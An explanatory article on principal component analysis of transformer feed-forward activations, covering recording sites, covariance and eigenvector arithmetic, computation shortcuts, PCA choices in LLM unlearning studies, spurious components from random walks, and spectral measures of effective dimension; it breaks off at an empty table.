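# Principal component analysis of transformer MLP activations and what the components represent

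## Feed-forward layers, activations and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method for describing how data points vary. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Karl Pearson described the idea in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. By 1991 Jeffrey Elman was applying PCA to the internal states of a small neural network as it processed sentences word by word (recounted in Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

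Researchers now apply PCA to large language models' activations, the vectors of numbers a model computes between input text and output. Many of these vectors come from the model's feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs).

### The transformer block and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. It passes through a stack of blocks, and each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Neither layer overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. If h is the vector that enters a block, the block computes

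h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because each block applies these two lines in turn, the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far. An MLP output is one term in that sum, so measuring the residual stream alone reveals little about any single feed-forward layer. This matters because many published PCA results come from the residual stream.

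Attention layers carry information between token positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately with the same weights. According to Barez and colleagues, feed-forward layers mainly transform features and retrieve facts. The formulas above omit a normalization step. Many models normalize the vector before it enters each layer, a design that *LLaMA* (2023) describes for Meta's first Llama models. The feed-forward layer then receives x, a rescaled copy of h′.

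### Inside the feed-forward layer

The original design comes from Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. It consists of an expansion, a nonlinearity and a contraction. Without the constant bias terms, it reads

MLP(x) = W_down σ(W_up x)

The matrix W_up expanded the vector from 512 entries to 2,048. The function σ (here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) then acted on each entry separately, and W_down reduced the vector back to 512 entries. Each of the 2,048 entries in the middle vector is a neuron.

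Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a gated version:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of one expanded vector scales the matching entry of the other. The gated layer has three matrices where the plain one has two, so Shazeer cut its hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to give both layers the same number of parameters. The gated variants mostly predicted held-out text better. Shazeer had no explanation for this and attributed it to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted one of the variants, SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

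The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 blocks, a residual stream of 4,096 entries and SwiGLU feed-forward layers with a width of 14,336, so its feed-forward matrices hold about 5.6 billion of its 8 billion parameters.

### Where to record

There are four natural places to record a vector in or around the layer.

| Recording site | Plain layer | Gated layer | Entries in Llama 3 8B |
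|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input | x | x | 4,096 |
| Pre-activation | W_up x | W_gate x | 14,336 |
| Hidden activations | σ(W_up x) | σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x | 14,336 |
| MLP output | W_down σ(W_up x) | W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x) | 4,096 |

The pre-activation row follows the convention in *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), a study of how variance spreads inside feed-forward layers. In a gated layer, W_up x would also be a defensible choice, since it too comes before the multiplication.

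Papers use the phrase "MLP activations" for vectors taken from different sites. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, use it for the hidden activations. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, use it for the MLP outputs, recorded after the down-projection. In Llama-3.1-8B, which both papers study, the hidden activations have 14,336 entries and the outputs have 4,096.

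The two sites can give quite different pictures. As Shafran and colleagues write it, the MLP output is a weighted sum of the columns of W_down, with the hidden activations as the weights:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … 

Here a₁ is the first neuron's activation and v₁ the first column. In Llama 3 8B this sum maps 14,336 numbers to 4,096, so W_down sends at least 10,240 independent directions in the hidden space to zero. Variation along those directions never reaches the residual stream. A PCA of the hidden activations could in principle rank such a direction highly, even though a PCA of the MLP output could not detect it.

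The sites also differ in what their coordinates mean. Inside the MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes are special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. Even so, hidden activations are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. PCA finds directions, but its results do not depend on what makes the neuron axes special. If the whole cloud of points is rotated, the components rotate with it.

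### Mean, covariance and components

Suppose someone records a vector of D entries for each of N tokens and stacks them as the rows of a matrix X. The mean μ is the average row. Subtracting it from every row centres the cloud on zero, and the covariance matrix is then

Σ = (X − μ)ᵀ(X − μ) / (N − 1)

The covariance matrix is a D-by-D table, where D is the number of entries in each activation vector. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells hold the covariance of each pair of entries, which measures how they vary together. For the hidden activations of Llama 3 8B, the table has about 205 million cells. Choices about centring, sampling and handling extreme values can alter the result.

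An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Σv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in the standard review *Principal component analysis*, show why PCA uses these directions. The variance of the data along a direction v of length one is vᵀΣv. Maximizing this while keeping the length at one means setting the derivative of vᵀΣv − λ(vᵀv − 1) with respect to v to zero, which gives Σv = λv. The variance along such a direction is then vᵀΣv = λvᵀv = λ, the eigenvalue.

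The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, or PC1. PC2 has the next largest, and so on. The components are orthogonal, and the data's coordinates along them are uncorrelated. A component's variance share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The few components with the largest variance are called the leading components ("dominant" in some papers), and the many with little variance each are called the minor components. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since −v satisfies the same equation as v.

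Two neurons are enough to show the arithmetic. Let each have a variance of 5 and let their covariance be 4:

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), which is 9 times the original vector. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) leaves that vector unchanged. The eigenvalues are therefore 9 and 1, and these two directions, scaled to length one, are PC1 and PC2. The total variance is 10, so PC1 accounts for 90% of it and PC2 for 10%, while each neuron alone accounts for half. PC1 captures the tendency of the two neurons to fire together, and PC2 captures the difference between them.

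Researchers have to interpret the components after computing them. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, with nine measurements of each. PC1 accounted for 78.8% of the variance, and all nine measurements contributed to it with the same sign, so it represented overall size. PC2 accounted for 16.7% and contrasted length with height and width, an aspect of shape. It also helped separate what seem to be two kinds of animal.

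Language models can produce spectra at least as lopsided as the two-neuron example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, PC1 holds over 90% of the variance at five of the middle layers, measured on the layers' activations and not inside the MLP. Such a number is harder to interpret than in the teeth example, because massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, can create a huge PC1 almost on their own.

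### Why apply PCA to a language model

PCA is appealing partly because it needs only activations, not labels. A researcher who trains a classifier to find a direction for French text must first collect French and non-French examples, and will only find what the labels describe. PCA also orders its directions by how much variance they explain, so a researcher can examine the top ones first and drop the rest. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) describes PCA of residual-stream activations as a first-pass tool that works best when features behave roughly like directions that add together and the strongest directions are well above the noise. The components also give a fixed set of axes for comparing two versions of a model. Xiao and colleagues do this at the MLP output of Llama-3.1-8B by computing the components on the original model, running the same text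 through the altered version, and measuring how far the activations have moved along each axis.

Such comparisons usually involve further training, such as fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specific body of text. Shazeer's models, for instance, first learned to fill in missing stretches of web text and were then fine-tuned on question answering and other language tasks.

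Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model, such as private data or hazardous technical information, without retraining it from scratch. The forget set is the text containing the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is text on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the resulting model would match one that had never seen the forget set.

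Relearning is brief fine-tuning after unlearning, to test whether the removed knowledge comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) limit relearning to no more data than the forget set contained, without access to the original training corpus. The removed knowledge often returns even under these limits. In their tests on Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, one unlearning method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. Fine-tuning once on the forget set raised it back to about 77%.

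A sparse autoencoder (SAE), an alternative to PCA for finding directions, is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. The set usually contains several times D directions, which need not be at right angles. PCA returns at most D directions, all at right angles, and a typical vector has a nonzero coordinate along each.

### Variance, importance and meaning

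PCA ranks directions by variance, which can differ from their importance to the network's computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small standalone network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input. One depended on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, using the same kind of linear step to compute each answer from its second-to-last layer. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, while the hard one explained only around 5%. The first several components clearly separated the inputs by the easy feature but showed little trace of the hard one.

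Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. Another part arose because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several inequivalent ways, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, also speculates that the most complex and interesting signals in brain recordings may sit in the low-variance components. The experiments used a toy network with two features, so the percentages should not carry over to a language model's feed-forward layers, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers.

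A component's eigenvalue measures its variance, and a large one is not evidence that the component is important or meaningful. A component is important if altering it changes what the model does, and meaningful if its values track a property that a person can name, such as the size of a tooth. Importance and meaning therefore require different evidence.

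## How the components are computed

Computing principal components requires running text through the model and then applying standard linear algebra to the recorded activations. Most of the judgement is in choosing which vectors to record, which texts to use, and what to subtract or rescale before the algebra. Two people who choose differently can get different components from the same layer of the same model.

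### The procedure

1. Choose a recording site and a layer. Each layer gets its own PCA, since the fifth component in one layer has no particular relation to the fifth in the next.
2. Choose the texts and run them through the model.
3. Record one vector per token. A batch of B texts with T tokens each gives N = B × T vectors of D entries, which become the rows of the matrix X.
4. Subtract the mean vector from every row.
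5. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues, either from the covariance matrix or directly from the centred data.
6. Sort the components by eigenvalue, largest first, and keep the first k.

Researchers record activations with hooks, small functions that copy the input or output of a chosen part of the model whenever that part runs. Jha and Reagen attach one hook to the output of the up-projection and another to the input of the down-projection. Cohen's programming tutorial, *LLM breakdown 6/6*, records all four sites in GPT2-medium, where the vectors have 1,024 entries at the MLP's input and output and 4,096 in between. When the texts in a batch differ in length, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Cohen drops these tokens, along with the first token of each text. If the padding were kept, the PCA would partly measure the difference between text and padding.

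The direct route in step 5 is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors the centred matrix into three:

X − μ = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal components. Substituting the singular value decomposition into the covariance formula gives Σ = V S² Vᵀ / (N − 1), so the kth eigenvalue is s_k² / (N − 1), where s_k is the kth diagonal entry of S. Eigendecomposition of Σ and singular value decomposition therefore give the same result, apart from rounding.

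### Memory, time and shortcuts

The covariance matrix for Llama-3.1-8B's hidden MLP activations has 205 million entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, it takes about 0.8 GB per layer, or 26 GB for all 32 layers at once. The matrix for the MLP output has 17 million entries and takes 67 MB. Jha and Reagen need two matrices per layer, one on each side of the nonlinearity, and limit memory use by finishing one layer before starting the next.

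The activations can take more memory than the covariance matrix. One hidden vector takes 57 kB, so a million tokens take 57 GB. They don't all need to be stored, because running sums of x and xxᵀ are enough to compute the covariance. Jha and Reagen accumulated statistics this way for an image model, covering 3.2 million vectors per layer with 432 MB of extra memory for 12 layers.

An exact eigendecomposition takes time roughly proportional to D³, so it takes about 43 times as long for the hidden site as for the output. For GPT-2, with a hidden width of 3,072, Jha and Reagen's full calculation over 12 layers took 14.4 seconds on one graphics card. Cubic scaling implies about a hundred times as much work per layer at a width of 14,336. This is acceptable for a single analysis but becomes inconvenient when the analysis is repeated throughout training.

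Randomized SVD avoids computing the full covariance matrix. It multiplies the centred data by a small set of random vectors to find a small subspace that contains most of the leading variation, then does an exact decomposition inside that subspace. Xiao and colleagues say this takes O(NK²) operations for K components, against O(Nd²) for the full calculation, where N is the number of vectors and d is their width. O(NK²) looks too low, since reading the data matrix alone takes Nd operations. The usual version takes about NdK operations, which is still 128 times fewer than Nd² when K = 32 and d = 4,096.

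The shortcut works better for the leading components than for describing the whole spectrum. Jha and Reagen used it to estimate how many dimensions the hidden activations effectively use, and with 512 components the estimate was off by 95%. Using every component but only 10% of the tokens gave an error of 10%, but the error rose to about 30% with half the tokens, so this approximation was also erratic. Some of the error with 512 components probably came from how they ran the randomized method, because on the pre-activations it was off by 90%, while Lanczos iteration, another approximate method, came within 4% with the same number of components. Variance shares are easier to estimate because their denominator, the total variance, is the sum of the variances of the D entries and requires no decomposition.

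### Three published protocols

Xiao and colleagues fit their axes by running a separate randomized SVD on the MLP outputs of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, using every token of the forget set. They then average their results across layers, so the average for "component 5" combines results from 32 unrelated directions, each ranked fifth in its own layer.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, apply PCA to the activations entering a weight matrix and to the gradients at its output, which give the rate at which the training loss changes with each output entry. Training changes the matrix by a product of the two, and they remove the leading components from each before multiplying. The incoming activations are the MLP input for W_up and the hidden activations for W_down, so the recording site depends on the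 matrix. The components drift as the model changes, so Sondej and Yang refit them after every pass through the forget set, storing up to 48 GB of activations and gradients in memory.

Jha and Reagen train smaller models from scratch and compute exact covariance matrices before and after the nonlinearity. They calculate only the eigenvalues, not the eigenvectors. This saves memory, but it means their main analysis describes how variance is spread across directions without identifying those directions.

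| Protocol | Recording site | Texts | Calculation | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | MLP output | Forget set, every token | Randomized SVD on the original model | Components as fixed axes |
| Sondej and Yang | Inputs to MLP modules, gradients at their outputs | Forget set | PCA, refitted every pass | Mean direction, 24 activation and 36 gradient components |
| Jha and Reagen | Pre-activations and hidden activations | Batches during training, every token | Exact covariance | Eigenvalues |

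All three subtract the mean and leave the scale of each dimension alone.

### How the choices change the answer

If the sample includes every token, the covariance is the sum of the variation among tokens within each text and the variation between the averages of different texts. Averaging the activations over each text first removes the within-text part, so the resulting components can look much more like topics than components computed from all tokens. Using only the last token also gives one vector per text, but that vector still depends heavily on what the last token is. Either method may suit a study of how a model represents whole prompts, but all tokens are the more natural sample for studying a feed-forward layer's general behaviour.

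Pooling all tokens into one covariance matrix can obscure differences between token positions. When Jha and Reagen split GPT-2's tokens into early, middle and late positions, the pre-activations looked similar in all three groups. After the nonlinearity, the activations of late tokens had about twice as many effective dimensions as those of early tokens, mainly in the deeper layers.

Whether to include the first token position in the PCA should be decided separately, because a few extreme vectors there can dominate PC1. Sondej and Yang exclude the beginning-of-text marker from their unlearning loss for a different reason. Every text contains the marker, so disturbing its representation would also disturb harmless texts. Excluding a token from the loss does not necessarily exclude it from the PCA, so a protocol should state both choices.

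The components depend on which texts are used to compute them. Brandvain's biostatistics textbook gives an example from genetics. A PCA of genetic variation among Europeans resembled a map of Europe, partly because the sample covered the continent evenly. A sample of mostly Spaniards would have given a distorted map of Spain. A narrow forget set has a similar effect. On general text, a component can separate biology from other subjects. When all the text is about biology, that difference hardly varies, so it becomes part of the mean and the components describe differences within biology. Sondej and Yang tried different sources of text and got their best unlearning results from components fitted on the forget set itself.

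Forget sets are also small. The one for WMDP-Cyber, a benchmark of questions on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, has 203 questions with three short sentences each, or about 12,000 tokens at roughly 20 tokens per sentence. That is enough to give every direction at the MLP output some variance. But the covariance matrix of N centred vectors has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so more than 2,000 of the 14,336 components at the hidden site would have zero variance.

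**Centred or uncentred.** Without centring, the matrix under analysis is

XᵀX / N = C + μμᵀ

where C is the covariance with N in the denominator. The extra term adds weight along the mean direction. If the mean is long compared with the spread of the data, the first "component" will point almost exactly at it, and all the later ones must then be at right angles to it. Centring removes this term, but it also removes information that a researcher may want, such as whatever all biology texts have in common.

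Xiao and colleagues, like Sondej and Yang, centre the data for the PCA and then add the mean direction back as a "0th" component. This causes a small problem because the mean direction may not be orthogonal to the centred components. Xiao and colleagues' formula subtracts a vector's projections on all the components, including the mean direction, at once, so it subtracts any overlap twice. If the mean direction v₀ has a dot product of c with v₁, removing both from v₀ itself leaves −cv₁ instead of zero. Sondej and Yang remove the mean direction first and then remove the components from the remainder. This avoids the double subtraction, though the second step can reintroduce a little of the mean direction. Making the whole set orthogonal beforehand would solve both problems.

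**Raw or standardized dimensions.** Standardizing divides every dimension by its standard deviation, so that all have a variance of 1. Suppose one neuron has a variance of 100, another has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 5. On the raw data, PC1 points almost entirely along the first neuron and holds 99% of the variance. After standardizing, the matrix is

[[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

PC1 now weights both neurons equally and explains 75% of the variance. Standardizing stops a few high-variance dimensions from dominating, but it gives a neuron that almost never fires as much weight as any other. It also makes the components depend on the choice of coordinate axes, which is defensible for hidden activations, where each axis is a neuron, but harder to justify at the MLP output. Another advantage of using raw data is that the model's next matrix multiplies the raw values.

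Sondej and Yang searched for the numbers of activation and gradient components that gave the best unlearning, and found little difference between 12 and 48 for either. Xiao and colleagues also searched, and chose 32 components for one hazardous-knowledge dataset and 8 for another, counting the mean direction as a component. These numbers were chosen for each paper's purpose and don't mark a natural boundary between leading and minor components.

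Course notes from SOCR, a statistics resource at the University of Michigan, list three rules for choosing how many components to keep. Parallel analysis keeps components whose eigenvalues exceed those of comparable random data. The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the expected length of a piece of a randomly broken stick. For 4,096 dimensions, the longest piece is expected to be only 0.2% of the stick. Cross-validated reconstruction counts how many components help rebuild data held out from the fit. Language model activations are so uneven that components can pass the first two rules easily, so the third is probably more informative.

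### Checking that the components are stable

A simple check is to refit the PCA on part of the data. Xiao and colleagues kept their models fixed and refitted it on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the WMDP-Cyber forget set. The spectra and the broad patterns of change during unlearning and relearning were nearly identical. They then repeated the whole experiment, including the unlearning, at each size and found the same patterns.

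This is good evidence that the concentration of variance in a few components does not come from a small sample. It is weaker evidence about the minor components. A quarter of that forget set is probably about 3,000 tokens, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions, so the low-variance end of the spectrum could not have matched. All the subsets also contain the same kind of text.

The principal components can change direction between samples even when the eigenvalues stay the same. If two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 5.1 and 4.9, and PC1 points along (1, 1). If another sample gives a covariance of −0.1, the eigenvalues are the same, but PC1 points along (1, −1), at a right angle to before. In general, a small error in the covariance matrix mixes two components by an amount inversely proportional to the gap between their eigenvalues.

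A common rule of thumb puts the sampling error of an eigenvalue λ at about λ√(2/N). For 12,000 independent vectors this is 1.3% of λ, but tokens from the same sentence are not independent, so the real error is larger. The eigenvalues of neighbouring minor components often differ by less than this, so it makes little sense to interpret the 1,000th component on its own or match it with the 1,000th in another fit. It is better to study the subspace spanned by a block of such components, provided a clear gap separates the block's eigenvalues from the rest. If a component has a negative dot product with its counterpart in a reference fit, it can be multiplied by −1 to make the signs consistent.

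Another useful comparison is with an untrained model that has the same architecture and random weights. The untrained model's spectrum will not be flat, because common tokens recur and even random weights send similar inputs to similar outputs. Structure that appears in both models is therefore poor evidence of learning.

### Patterns that carry no meaning

Some data produces tidy components without containing anything tidy. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA returns for a random walk, where each point is the previous point plus a random step:

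x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

They were interested in the path of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics is general. When there are far more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost at right angles to one another. The dot product of two points then depends only on how many steps they share. For a long walk of n steps, the eigenvectors of the centred table of dot products approach cosine waves, with eigenvalues close to n²/(π²k²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the kth component's variance share is

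6 / (π²k²)

PC1 holds 61% of the random walk's variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%, even though the steps were drawn at random with no preferred direction. The walk's coordinate along component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Along PC1 the walk moves from one end to the other, and along PC2 it goes out and comes back. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

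The residual stream is also a running sum. A PCA of one token's path through the 32 blocks of Llama-3.1-8B has 33 points in 4,096 dimensions, so a smooth arch would be unsurprising even if successive updates were largely unrelated. This does not directly apply to PCA of MLP outputs, because they are individual updates to the sum and a PCA that pools many texts usually has more vectors than dimensions.

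Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein point out that PCA sorts the eigenvalues, so a flat spectrum still slopes downwards in a finite sample, even when the vectors are independent. For 12,000 independent vectors with equal variance in all 4,096 directions, standard random-matrix theory predicts eigenvalues from about 0.17 to 2.5 times the true variance. Noise would therefore produce part of the decline in a long tail of minor components.

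Smoothness is the more general cause of wave-like components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn showing that PCA finds oscillations in signals that only change slowly, or that are shifted copies of one another. If the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them, shifting all the points leaves the similarities unchanged, and waves are the patterns that keep their form under such a shift. Dyer and Kording also show three very different datasets, one shaped like a dinosaur, that have the same principal components. An arch of activations across years or token positions may therefore reflect only that neighbouring points resemble each other.

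Language-model researchers have a similar ongoing dispute about the residual stream rather than the MLP. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks on a grid or ring whose nodes were unrelated words. With enough context, a PCA of the average vector for each word reproduced the grid or ring. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganizes its representations to fit the context. They also found that altering the vectors along these components affected the model's ability to predict a valid next node.

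*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account. Induction circuits are sets of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Some of these heads mix each token's vector with the previous token's, and in a random walk the previous token is always a neighbour on the graph. One round of this mixing on random vectors was enough to recreate the picture. The mixing is again a form of smoothing, but over the graph rather than over time. On a ring, the smoothest waves are one sine and one cosine, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

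The random-vector control undermines the picture as evidence of reorganization, but it does not rule reorganization out. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both layouts at once, in orthogonal principal subspaces, which they consider hard to explain by local copying alone. When they copied late-layer residual-stream activations from one run into another, almost all of the preference for one graph transferred. Pushing activations along the difference between the graphs moved predictions in the intended direction, while control vectors of the same length, or from shuffled labels, did not. They favour an account in which copying and genuine inference of the graph operate in parallel.

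## How variance is spread across components

A layer's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, form its spectrum. A feed-forward layer has thousands of eigenvalues, so researchers usually reduce the spectrum to one or two summary numbers. Two such numbers for the same layer can differ by a factor of more than twenty, so a claim that a layer "uses 700 dimensions" is hard to interpret without the formula used to compute it.

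### Three ways to summarize a spectrum

Let λ₁ to λ_D be the eigenvalues and p₁ to p_D their variance shares. The participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The participation ratio, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, measures the effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 when a single direction holds all the variance and D, the total number of dimensions, when every direction holds the same amount. For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.52. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen) gives several forms of this formula, one of which mistakenly squares the eigenvalues inside the numerator's sum as well. For the same eigenvalues, that form gives 66, although there are only three dimensions.

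The entropy-based rank has the same range but uses the Shannon entropy of the variance shares:

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − … − p_D ln p_D)

In the example the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.639, so the rank is about 1.89.

Early enrichment measures how top-heavy a spectrum is. If S_k is the combined share of the first k components, a flat spectrum has S_k = k/D. Early enrichment adds up how far the real curve lies above this line:

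EEE = (2/D) × [(S₁ − 1/D) + (S₂ − 2/D) + … + (S_D − 1)]

In the example, the cumulative shares are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, against 0.33, 0.67 and 1 for a flat spectrum. The gaps add up to 0.7, and multiplying by 2/3 gives a score of about 0.47. A flat spectrum scores 0, and the maximum score is 1 − 1/D, which is 0.67 here and almost exactly 1 in a real layer.

The participation ratio depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, because squaring makes small shares negligible. The entropy-based rank is more sensitive to the tail. If PC1 keeps its 80% but the other 20% is spread evenly over 1,000 directions instead of two, the participation ratio rises only from 1.52 to 1.56, while the entropy-based rank rises from 1.89 to about 6.6. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to text embeddings, gives the same reason why they differ on heavy-tailed spectra.

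Some papers apply the entropy formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots shrinks the relative differences, so the spectrum looks flatter. For eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1, the result is 2.63 instead of 1.89. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calculates "effective rank" this way, so its values are not comparable with entropy-based ranks computed from eigenvalues.

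### Before and after the nonlinearity

For *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2-style models with 125 to 350 million parameters and LLaMA-style models with 71 million to 1.3 billion. They tracked all three measures before and after the nonlinearity throughout training, and compared the two spectra using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical spectra and at most 0.69.

The main finding is that the nonlinearity spreads variance more evenly across components. In the standard 125-million-parameter GPT-2, variance was concentrated in the leading components before the nonlinearity. After it, the participation ratio and entropy were higher and early enrichment was lower.

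Jha and Reagen describe this as the nonlinearity putting variance back into inactive directions. Their eigenvalues do not identify directions, but the layer's dimensions confirm this description. The MLP input has 768 entries and W_up is a linear map, so the pre-activations can vary along at most 768 of the 3,072 hidden directions. The median participation ratio of the hidden activations was 1,002, and a participation ratio cannot exceed the number of directions with any variance. The nonlinearity must therefore have created variance in directions that previously had none. At that ratio, at least 12% of the variance must lie outside the original 768 dimensions.

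Jha and Reagen also say that the nonlinearity "reorders" the spectrum, but their measurements cannot establish this. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the largest share of variance before the nonlinearity with the largest share after it, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, so it cannot show whether the old PC1 is still the leading direction.

The size of the change varies with depth and nonlinearity. The table compares ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, in the 125-million-parameter model with and without normalization layers. Perplexity measures prediction error on held-out text, so lower is better. A value of 3 means the predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

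| Model | Change across the nonlinearity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, normalized | Participation ratio rises gradually during training, to the higher final level | 2.71 |
| ReLU, normalized | Participation ratio rises sooner but settles lower | 2.77 |
| GELU, no normalization | Almost none in the first six layers: early enrichment stays near 1 and divergence near 0 | 3.22 |
| ReLU, no normalization | Participation ratio grows roughly 20-fold to 300-fold in the first two layers; early enrichment afterwards is about 0.3 to 0.5 | 2.99 |

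In all four models, the deeper layers reached higher participation ratios after the nonlinearity than the early layers did, and kept them throughout training. In the GELU model without normalization, the early layers' output had nearly all its variance in a few directions. ReLU spread the variance across more directions and reversed 46% of the increase in perplexity caused by removing normalization. Leaky ReLU, which lets through a fraction of each negative value, reversed 28%.

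In GPT-2 models trained on 26 billion tokens of web text, the participation ratio fell in the middle and deep layers when the models had no position encoding to supply information about token order. It did not fall this way with RoPE, a common encoding that rotates attention vectors according to position. Perplexity was 16.8 without RoPE and 15.2 with it.

### Normalization and the optimizer

The placement of normalization made a larger difference than the choice between GELU and ReLU. Pre-LN normalizes the input to each attention or feed-forward layer, and Post-LN normalizes the residual stream after adding the layer's output. Mix-LN uses Post-LN in the early blocks and Pre-LN in the later ones. In GPT-2 with a hidden width of 3,072, the median participation ratio of the hidden activations was 1,002 with Pre-LN, 274 with Mix-LN and 240 with Post-LN. Doubling the width raised the median to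 1,822 with Pre-LN but lowered it to 233 with Mix-LN and 71 with Post-LN.

Pre-LN also gave the lowest perplexity in GPT-2, but the ranking was different in the LLaMA-style models. With 70 million parameters, Post-LN did best and Pre-LN worst. Pre-LN did best at 130 million, and Mix-LN beat it at 250 million. At 1.3 billion, Mix-LN training collapsed after 7,000 steps and ended with a perplexity of 1,457, compared with 21 for Pre-LN.

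Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, a simpler version that does not subtract the mean, left the overall range of participation ratios much the same. Jha and Reagen infer from this that the layer-by-layer structure also persists. Their inference is harder to accept for GELU and ReLU, where a layer's participation ratio under one normalization method explained only 14% and 17%, respectively, of the variation under the other.

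The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how variance is spread. AdamW is a standard choice, while Muon and Dion even out each update so that a few directions do not dominate it. In GPT-2 models with 350 million parameters, AdamW produced very concentrated pre-activations in the early layers. The nonlinearity then raised the participation ratio sharply, but in the early and middle layers it remained lower than with Muon or Dion. Muon's pre-activations were already spread out, so the nonlinearity changed them least. Muon also had the lowest perplexity, at 25.7, against 27.7 for Dion and 33.2 for AdamW. A large increase in participation ratio across the nonlinearity can therefore reflect concentrated pre-activations rather than an especially effective layer.

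Jha and Reagen propose using spectra to monitor training and to choose between designs. Within a single run, the pre-activation participation ratio had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss at every width tested. But both change steadily during training, so they would correlate strongly even if they had little to do with each other. Comparing final models of different widths is also weak evidence, because a wider layer has both more parameters to lower the loss and more directions over which variance can spread. Among the models without normalization layers, a higher participation ratio did not always accompany better perplexity. Constraining the feed-forward weight vectors to a fixed length gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.12, while limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector gave a ratio of about 200 and a better perplexity of 3.00.

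### What extra width adds

If extra neurons all added useful directions, both measures of effective dimension should grow with the width of the layer. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, tested this on the hidden activations of LLaMA-style models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters. These sizes are nominal because they trained each model at eight hidden widths, from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. They fitted a power law, rank ∝ D^β, where D is the hidden width. Doubling the width doubles the rank if β = 1, but raises it by only 41% if β = 0.5.

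| Model | Participation ratio, narrowest to widest | Its exponent β | Entropy-based rank, narrowest to widest | Its exponent β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
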